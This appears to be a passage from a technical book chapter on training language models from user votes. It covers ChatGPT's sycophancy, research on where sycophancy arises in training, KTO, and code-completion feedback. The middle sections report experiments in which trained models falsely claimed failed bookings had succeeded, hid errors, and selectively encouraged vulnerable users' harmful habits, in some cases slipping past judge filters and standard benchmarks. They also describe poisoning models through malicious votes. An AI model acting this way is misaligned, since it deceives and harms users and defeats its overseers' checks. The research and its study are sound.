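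The evidence is partly circular because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported a sycophancy score. If the same grading method produced both, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. A separate grader not used in training would have made the evidence stronger. On the related problem of detecting mental health issues, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

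Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. That October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By then customers could pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", as OpenAI had promised. Training without a reward for approval would not remove the pressure to please users, because managers who choose between versions by how often people return are also selecting for approval.

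By 2026 OpenAI was checking its live experiments for specific harms. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm or emotional dependence in answers from those experiments. OpenAI also simulated long conversations with users at risk of these harms.

A launch in August 2026 raised some doubt about the promise to block releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers new models for ChatGPT, shows that the share of acceptable replies in simulated self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with one of the new ones, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that its live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would investigate the disagreement. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a live test than to a warning from another source. This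 time the live test at least measured the harm in question, and the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. But dangerous conversations are rare, and a live experiment can easily include too few of them to show a difference.

The August document has no section on sycophancy, so the public has no figure to compare with those from 2025. OpenAI may still be testing for sycophancy, and legal action may bring out more information. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

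### Should votes still be a reward?

Critics pointed out that OpenAI did not promise in either of its posts to stop using thumbs votes as a reward. The company promised better tests, which might catch the next sycophantic model before launch, but training on approval would keep producing such models.

OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is a good argument for using thumbs-down data, since users who press thumbs-down have often found a wrong fact, broken code or an ignored instruction. It is a weak argument for using thumbs-up data, because users may reward flattery as readily as a good answer. Even a thumbs-down is ambiguous when the model has told the user an unwelcome truth.

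Developers can also learn from complaints without rewarding approval. OpenAI's tests for the August 2026 models include conversations in which users had flagged a factual error in an earlier model's answer. A separate model with web access checks the new models' answers for mistakes. The complaints determine which questions OpenAI uses in these tests, but users' opinions don't affect the score.

It is unclear whether thumbs votes still serve as a reward for ChatGPT's main models. However, OpenAI did train GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer each request, partly on how often users preferred the responses and when they switched models.

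### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Many researchers blame sycophancy in general on training with people's preferences, and they have evidence that people reward it. According to Yang and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people, and reward models trained on people's choices, often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. In experiments published in 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers to personal questions more highly and were more willing to use the model again, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair their conflicts.

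These results show that preference data can teach sycophancy, but not that it causes most sycophancy, because a model might already be sycophantic before it is trained on preferences. The evidence on this is conflicting. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' opinions after pretraining alone, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 rerun of one of their tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's pretrained models.

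Yang and colleagues looked for the source in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They gave every copy three tests:

- **SycEval** asks questions about mathematics and medicine, then has a simulated user dispute the answer with increasingly elaborate arguments. The score reflects how often the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one.
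- **The Perez test** describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on a matter of opinion. The score is how often it sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice. It counts answers that validate the user emotionally, avoid giving direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

The table shows each model's score after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training.

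| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Perez | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in another four, so the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. In all nine, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward.

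The 92% figure, which comes from Tülu 3's result on the Perez test, somewhat understates preference training's contribution because it is measured from zero rather than from the 50% a neutral model would score. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after supervised fine-tuning and 42.0 points above after preference training, so the earlier stages still account for 83% of the effect. The largest single rise after supervised fine-tuning came from a stage that used no preference data. OLMo 3's score on the same test rose by 11.7 points during its last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

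Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They recorded each model's internal activity when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a measure of sycophancy. To check this measure, they added the difference to each model's activity as it wrote answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, SmolLM3's sycophancy rose from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42, but OLMo 3's barely changed. The researchers then measured how strongly each training example produced the same pattern. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many of the former. Consistent with the usual view, the preferred answers in all three models' preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, so this data did push towards sycophancy, but only weakly.

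The study acknowledges an important limitation. Many of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that the small models learned by imitation may therefore have originated in people's preference for flattery during that earlier training.

### Two habits under one name

A study from the month before, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why earlier results conflicted. It tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions and separated two things that most tests of sycophancy combine: how firmly a model holds its answer and how far the user's opinion moves it.

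They measured firmness as a gap in log-probability:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(answer the user suggests)

The "push" is how much the user's remark reduces this gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested one 0.1. The gap is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, so a remark with a push of 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.3, the gap would be only about 0.5, and the same remark would change the answer.

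This is a problem for any test that only counts changed answers. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models' gaps between 2 and 20 times larger, so the models changed their answers less often even when users' remarks influenced them just as much. A developer could mistake a model that rarely changes its answers for an honest one. The larger gaps also make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right.

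Even models that had only been pretrained deferred to the user's claim when it came before the question. They also gave slightly more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training kept roughly the same order.

The results were different for giving in during a conversation, which the researchers tested by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." after the model had answered. Pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training abandoned them more often than its pretrained version did, at every level of firmness in the pushback. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

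This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that pretrained models gave up correct answers more often than fine-tuned ones. The wording of the challenge probably explains much of the difference. Both studies tested the pretrained model underlying Tülu 3. It scored 59% on SycEval, where the user argues for a different answer. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, it switched about half the time when the user named an alternative, but at most a fifth of the time when the user only expressed doubt. A rival answer seems to serve as evidence for a pretrained model, whereas a trained assistant also changes its answer when given no new information.

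Together the two studies make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these models, though it may still matter in some training recipes. Yao and colleagues cite the paper on OLMo 3's preference pairs (discussed in the section on ranked answers), which found that the tendency to give in when challenged grew mainly at the preference stage.

### What this means for the April update

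Neither study tested the effect of live users' votes. Other models or fixed rules labelled most of the preference pairs for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, as the section on ranked answers described. A ChatGPT user rating an answer about their own business plan has feelings about the plan that a labelling model lacks. Finding little effect from model- and rule-labelled pairs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of users' votes. The models tested were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

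The findings fit OpenAI's diagnosis better than they may appear to. OpenAI said that its primary reward had been holding ChatGPT's sycophancy in check, which implies that the tendency was already there, and it never claimed that votes had created it. Earlier stages of training could have produced the tendency, and the votes could have weakened that restraint.

Votes could also have this effect without anyone rewarding a false statement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots and had the replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the results with supervised learning, including a version of GPT-4o. The warm models made errors 7 percentage points more often than the originals on factual and medical questions, and 11 points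 more often when the user had stated a false belief. The gap also widened when users said they were sad. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as before or better, so the warmth itself was probably responsible.

If users give more thumbs-up to warm answers, a developer who trains on those votes may get a model that is warmer and more willing to confirm users' mistakes. This plausibly explains what happened in April 2025, but it is untested. The direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the vote reward and one without, and compare them on measures such as those used by Yang and colleagues. OpenAI's posts report no such comparison. Meta made a similar comparison for heart reactions, but measured only helpfulness and safety, not whether the models had become more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

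## An experiment with simulated users who reward harmful answers

ChatGPT users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update almost at once because so many of them received it. A model that gave bad advice to only one user in fifty would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024; formally published 2025) showed that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can produce such a model, at least when another language model plays the users. The experiment used a recent training method designed for votes on single answers.

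### Learning from one answer at a time

DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same request, but a thumbs-up rates only one answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method for this kind of data. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

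Each training example is an input, one output and a label, good or bad. KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO:

*r* = log(π(*y*) / ref(*y*))

The loss depends on the label:

- good: *w*(good) × (1 − sigmoid(β(*r* − *z*)))
- bad: *w*(bad) × (1 − sigmoid(β(*z* − *r*)))

Here *z* is the reference point, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two weights *w* set how much good and bad examples count. Training reduces the loss by moving *r* above *z* for good answers and below it for bad ones.

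Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer whose log-ratio is 2. The reference point is 0.5, β is 0.1 and the weight is 1. Then β(*r* − *z*) is 0.15, the sigmoid of 0.15 is 0.54, and the loss is 0.46. A thumbs-down on the same answer would give a loss of 0.54. Before training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every example has a loss of 0.5.

The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over answers the policy generates. It keeps the policy from lowering the loss through changes that raise the log-ratios of all answers equally, so the policy has to learn what sets the approved answer apart. For example, if a change raised the approved answer's log-ratio from 2 to 4 and the average from 0.5 to 2.5, the loss would still be 0.46. Calculating the average exactly would mean generating many new answers,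 so KTO estimates it by pairing each request in a small batch with the answer to a different request. It averages the log-ratios of these pairs and replaces a negative result with zero.

The weights compensate for uneven data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the good examples should usually have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, so with one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. The researchers suggest giving the bad examples more weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic answers. The weights don't help with answers that users didn't rate. KTO has no term for these, so the developer must leave them out or guess what the silence means.

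KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. When the policy strongly favors the rejected answer in a pair, DPO gives that pair nearly the maximum weight. KTO gives an answer little weight when its log-ratio is far from the reference point in either direction. With β at 0.1, a thumbs-up on an answer whose log-ratio is 50 below the reference point gets less than a thirtieth of the weight of one at the reference point. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but it can also make the model ignore a rare and difficult example that it needed to learn from.

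Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary votes, especially when one kind of vote is much more common than the other. For paired choices, they expect DPO to do better if the data is clean and consistent, and KTO if it is noisy or contradictory.

The researchers compared KTO and DPO on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods performed about equally well. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly so on two. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still solved 50.0% after KTO using only one answer from each pair. For one Llama model, KTO outperformed DPO even when the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

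These are strong results for a method that uses less information per example. But the researchers got their labels by splitting comparisons, marking each winner good and each loser bad. The experiments show that KTO can learn without pairs, but they don't test how well it handles the skewed set of answers that users choose to rate. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to models that refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it word by word.

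### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, the current model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 as the user would. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth counted as thumbs-down, and the rest got no vote. The researchers trained the model on these votes with KTO and started the next round with the updated model, so the data was always on-policy. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

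Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 starting prompts for four settings, which the researchers divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, theft and hotel reservations.

| Setting | Sub-environments | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to continue | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
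| Booking help | 4 | Not hearing about an error | To report bookings that never happened, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 8 | A good mood after taking the action | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, the model tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event for the user, but the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users gave low ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, it often said that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned the plan, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Real users can also reward a false claim of success in good faith when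 they thank a chatbot for work it hasn't done.

The instructions made this deception easier for the model to learn by stating that the user would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it. They also prohibited giving ticket details without a successful search, so the model broke an instruction when it invented a booking.

In the setting about risky actions, the user is unsure whether to try something such as gambling or skipping medication. A language model estimates how likely the user is to do it after reading the answer. If the user does it, they report a pleasant experience in the next message, and their good mood raises the rating of the model's reply. The model being trained learned to give encouragement, although no simulated user asked for it, because it led to happier users later in the conversation.

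The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on risky actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The researchers saw similar changes in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations. The model learned more slowly, but the results were similar, so KTO itself is probably not the cause.

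### Harm for one user in fifty

Most people who ask a therapy chatbot about their gambling presumably don't want it to encourage them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in that setting into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that supported the harmful habit, and the others gave high ratings to answers that discouraged it. Each conversation began with notes about the user, as if from a chatbot's memory. The notes for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the notes for the others suggested that they were independent.

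Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice. In one pair of tests, the researchers kept a user's story and question the same and changed only the character traits in the notes. The model encouraged a relapse in one version and argued against it in the other.

A small calculation shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose gameable users rate honest advice 3 out of 10 and encouragement 8, while everyone else rates honest advice 7 and encouragement 2. The average ratings are then:

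- honest advice for everyone: 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.92
- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.12
- encouragement for gameable users only: 0.02 × 8 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.02

If the model encouraged everyone, its ratings would fall sharply, so the honest majority's ratings protect that majority. They don't protect the minority, whose conversations contain different notes. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that when people disagree about answers to the *same* input, KTO moves the policy towards the majority's choice. When the input reveals which group a user belongs to, the two groups' ratings no longer conflict, and the model can give each group the answers it rates highly.

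The same numbers show how an average hides the harm. Satisfaction rises from 6.92 to 7.02, which looks like a small improvement, and an A/B test would favour the new model. At most 2% of its answers are harmful. If a reviewer reads 50 conversations chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a gameable user. Yet 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would be 10 million people. (The figure of 2% is the smallest share that the researchers tested, not an estimate of how many real users are gameable.)

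The way the researchers chose votes could also have increased the minority's influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs-up examples, so if the researchers ranked all conversations together, gameable users who got the encouragement they wanted could have supplied up to about a third of those examples. Something similar may happen in a real product if people with strong feelings vote more often.

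Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, since telling the model outright that someone is gullible might make gameable users too easy to identify. This time, half of the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the opening messages contained very little evidence of the user's group, and the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

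When the opening messages were identical, the model could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful answers to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. Removing sensitive notes from a chatbot's memory would therefore not be enough to prevent targeting. A developer also can't list in advance every group whose results need checking, because the model can target users by any trait that predicts their votes.

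The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering. The model nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, a woman wanted a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. In its reasoning, the model described her as easily influenced and continued, "I'll use this to my advantage." Written reasoning doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations. Still, the model almost never changed its advice when given the chance to reason first.

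### Safety data and a model judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety data, taken from Anthropic's comparisons and a similar public dataset, into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The calculation above makes this less surprising, because general examples of good behaviour reinforce what the model already does with most users and include few conversations with the clues that trigger the harm.

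The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter:

- a simple question about whether the chatbot's answers were harmful;
- the same question with a long list of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed;
- the simple question again, but with the harmful conversations used as thumbs-down examples instead of being thrown away.

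Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the advantages of the last two didn't work. Filtering backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped inventing successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. This is harder to notice, because a user will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never realise that the model brought up the weather to cover up an error.

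In that setting, the judge could see the error message, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It still let many of the subtler conversations through, as it did in the setting about risky actions.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Of the answers that pass a filter, those that only just pass are likely to please a gameable user most. Training on these moves the model towards the filter's limit, and its answers to new prompts can then go over it. The minimum helpfulness score that Meta's researchers suggested for heart reactions could have the same weakness. A developer using such a limit would need to check the trained model's behaviour as well as the answers that passed the filter.

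Another approach is to show evaluators a plausible simulated outcome of the advice before asking for feedback, as Liang (2025) does in *RLHS*. In tests on online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, this method substantially improved on ordinary feedback training, including in human evaluations. It would suit the booking problem well, since someone who has seen that the ticket is missing has no reason to reward the lie. It would probably help less with a user who wants permission to gamble and expects to win.

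### Sycophancy and toxicity scores

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on three existing tests. The first measures how a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how the opinion changes the model's feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The third measures how often the model writes something toxic when it completes each of 400 sentences 25 times.

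Even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original Llama model. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety data made some models score better than the original, although it had barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

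The harmful behaviour spread beyond the training prompts. For example, the model trained to nudge users towards risky actions also lied consistently about bookings, a task it had never trained on. The more likely explanation for the good scores is that quiz questions contain none of the clues that trigger the behaviour. The benchmark results in the previous section are therefore also limited as evidence about sycophancy, since a model could do well on general prompts and still flatter particular users.

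A model judge could recognise overt harm in therapy-style and political conversations when they resembled those used in training. Only the developer has such conversations, so an outside tester using a public benchmark would be at a serious disadvantage. Developers should examine each answer that a judge flags, because a targeted problem would produce a low overall rate of flagged answers.

### Do simulated users prove anything?

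The obvious objection is that the researchers built their result into the experiment. They told the model playing a gameable user in the overspending conversations that this user wanted the chatbot to approve of the overspending. The booking software always failed, and risky actions always turned out enjoyable.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the experiment are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that this behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. For that, it is enough that a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful answers, perhaps because they like being agreed with, don't see the consequences yet or can't tell what the chatbot has done. Williams and colleagues add that repeatedly training a model on real people's votes in these settings would be expensive and possibly unethical. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues did use real people, and found that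 training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers.

This reply is convincing that such users exist, but less convincing that a model could easily find them. In the calculation above, encouragement increases the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to make that likely. The experiment provided very clear clues in its notes and simulated users who voted consistently, whereas real clues are weaker and real votes are rare and noisy.

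The experiment also used users' ratings as the only reward, while OpenAI and Meta combined ratings with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The effects in a real product could therefore be much milder, though the GPT-4o update shows that other rewards don't always counteract the influence of users' ratings.

Later research supports parts of the argument. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. In a separate analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average: those that might leave users with false beliefs, those in which users handed moral judgements to the chatbot, and those in which they handed over personal decisions.

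So real users sometimes reward answers that may be bad for them. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users also seemed less pleased once they recognised the harm. Conversations in which they had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, often with regret, had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. Where users had come to believe something false, the share was above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

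Sharma and colleagues then tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to bring out such behaviour. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were harmful. Such a reward model wouldn't teach a chatbot to exploit people, but it might not stop the chatbot from learning to do so from users' votes.

Newer models can also exploit a user's weaknesses when they have a reason to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant with a hidden aim, such as getting an airline customer to accept a voucher instead of a larger refund. They compared messages that differed by one sentence, such as one saying that money was tight or that it was not an issue. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money trouble to push the company's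 option. Among the nine open models, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no problem. One of the newest models, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pursued the hidden aim.

In that study, the aim came from an instruction rather than from training on votes, so the study doesn't show that feedback would teach the same behaviour. It confirms that filtering is difficult. Models used as judges without special training recognised exploitative replies with an average accuracy of at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

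Real people also don't divide neatly into two permanent groups. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that susceptibility changed with the wording and context of a conversation, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Someone who normally wants honest advice may want reassurance after a bad day. A model would have to recognise when a person is susceptible instead of which people are, which may be harder, but many more than 2% of users could be affected at some point.

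None of these studies trained a model on live votes and then checked whether it treated vulnerable users differently. A company that already trains on votes could check this without exposing anyone to the new model, by running the old and new models on stored conversations from users who had mentioned distress, debt or addiction.

### Votes cast in bad faith

The gameable users in the experiment voted sincerely, but some real users may vote to change the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT, that a single ordinary user's votes could change the claims in a model's outputs.

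The simplest defence is to limit how much any one person can contribute, as OpenAI did with customers' prompts for InstructGPT. The limit should be a fixed number of votes rather than a share of the total, because Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, even among many honest ones. It should apply to people instead of accounts where the developer can tell the difference. If each account can contribute ten votes, someone who wants to cast a thousand needs a hundred accounts, and that many accounts voting for the same unusual claim are easier to notice.

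Developers can also require several unrelated users to support a change before training on it. Votes are a reasonable guide to whether an explanation was clear, but developers can rely on sources or experts to judge whether it was true. Before release, they can compare the old and new models' answers to a fixed set of factual questions and investigate any that changed without a good reason. If they record which votes they used to train each version, they can later remove a suspicious group of votes and retrain.

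Meta's filter for trolls could help too, but it might also remove honest people with unusual needs. A limit on votes per person would not have affected the gameable users in the main experiment. Williams and colleagues never reused a starting prompt, so no simulated user cast enough votes to reach a limit.

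## Accepted and rejected code suggestions: Cursor Tab and GitHub Copilot

Programmers give a coding assistant implicit feedback when they accept or reject its suggestions. GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, show suggestions in grey text while the programmer types. Pressing Tab inserts the suggestion, and pressing Escape or typing something else dismisses it. Companies first used this feedback to decide which suggestions to hide. In 2025, Cursor described how it trains its suggestion model on it, producing a new version every couple of hours.

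### What a Tab press records

Each record contains the state of the code, one suggestion, and whether the programmer pressed Tab to accept it. Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function that averages a list of prices. The assistant suggests dividing the sum of the prices by the number of prices, and she accepts. The input is the code around her cursor, the output is the suggested line, and the feedback is her acceptance.

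Programmers often accept a suggestion first and check it later, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a study from JetBrains, which makes code editors. Pressing Tab may therefore mean that a programmer thinks the suggestion is right, or only that she wants to look at it. If she accepts a line that crashes when a list is empty, then notices the bug and deletes the line ten seconds later, the suggestion is still recorded as a success.

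Rejections are harder to interpret than acceptances. A programmer might ignore a correct line because she was already typing it, was thinking about something else, or wanted to write the function another way. There is also no second suggestion to compare it with, as there was in Copilot Arena, which showed two at once.

Early on, GitHub Copilot's editor extension checked whether accepted suggestions stayed in the code. Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the extension and reported in *copilot internals* (2022) that it ran this check 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes after acceptance. A suggestion counted as surviving if the edits since acceptance came to less than half its length in words. A ten-word suggestion would therefore count as surviving if the programmer changed four words, even if one of those changes fixed a mistake.

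Thirty seconds after the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, the program also captured the code at that spot. After a rejection, this could show what the programmer had wanted instead. Thakkar guessed that GitHub used these snapshots for training.

GitHub still measures, in some form, how much suggested code survives. *The road to better completions* reports that a newer model brought 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Counting retained characters is better than counting Tab presses because it accounts for both the size of a suggestion and whether the programmer kept it. It would still miss a bug triggered by an empty list unless somebody ran the code on one.

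### Hiding suggestions that programmers would reject

A bad suggestion briefly distracts the programmer. The older solution is a small separate model that predicts whether a suggestion is worth showing.

By 2022, Copilot had a filter for deciding when to request a suggestion. Thakkar found that it was a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability with the sigmoid function. If the probability was below 15%, Copilot didn't request a suggestion. GitHub confirmed in *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) that Copilot used "contextual filtering" and that the company had improved it.

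The weights were in the program, so Thakkar could read them. An opening parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of 0.932 and a closing one had a weight of −0.999. The difference of 1.931 multiplies the odds by about 7. A request that scored 50% after an opening parenthesis would score about 13% after a closing one, and the programmer would see no suggestion. The lower weight makes sense because a closing parenthesis often means that the expression is finished.

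Thakkar didn't establish what the score was trained to predict. Cursor's researchers later guessed that it was the chance of acceptance.

In more recent data from live use, JetBrains reports that only 31% of the completions its models generate reach the screen. Most of the others are dropped because the programmer has typed something else by the time they are ready. Programmers accept about 31% of the completions they see, or roughly one in ten of those generated. The rest use computing time or take up the programmer's attention.

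The company tested two models to reduce this waste. A trigger model decides whether to generate a completion, using 120 inputs such as typing speed. A filter model decides whether to show a finished completion, using a few hundred more inputs that describe the completion and how the language model produced it. Both consist of many small decision trees, which run fast enough to keep up with typing. JetBrains trained them with accepted completions as positive examples and dismissed or ignored ones as negative examples, so a correct line that the programmer overlooked counted against similar lines.

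The table shows how each model changed the results in A/B tests. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the test | 278 | 205 | 157 | 3,511 |
| Accept rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Rate of explicit dismissals | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

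The filter greatly increased the accept rate, but programmers probably got less code from the tool. For example, suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and a filter then hides 40, including 4 they would have accepted. They now accept 26 of 60. The accept rate has risen from 30% to 43%, a relative increase of 44%, while the number of accepted suggestions has fallen by 13%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the Kotlin results.

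All three results for the filter were losses. None was statistically significant, but the tests were small and JetBrains had seen the same loss when it ran the models on stored data, so the filter may still have caused a real loss. The trigger test had many more users and could detect a loss as small as 2.4%.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on how much unwanted suggestions disturb people, which neither number measures. The trade-off is clearer for the trigger model, because it cut the number of generated completions by 13.8%. The model blocked around 20% of requests, but the reduction was smaller because programmers who saw fewer completions changed their behavior in ways that triggered more requests.

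A filter also biases the data used to train the next one. Users cannot accept a suggestion they never see, so the logs contain no evidence that hiding it was a mistake. JetBrains must switch off its existing models to collect unbiased data for new ones. Switching off the filter makes the product noticeably worse, so the company has much less data for training filters than for training triggers.

### What predicts a Tab press

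Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion depends on the programmer as well as the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 programmers at a large technology company over six months. The programmer's recent habits were among the best predictors. Acceptance was more likely among programmers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the past week, and among those who received suggestions less often. It was also more likely in projects where the acceptance rate was already high.

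Almost nothing the researchers measured about an individual suggestion, including its length and its similarity to the code before it, made a significant difference to whether programmers accepted it. Quality can still matter, because the most important factor is whether the suggestion matches what the programmer intends to write, and no log contains that intention when the suggestion appears.

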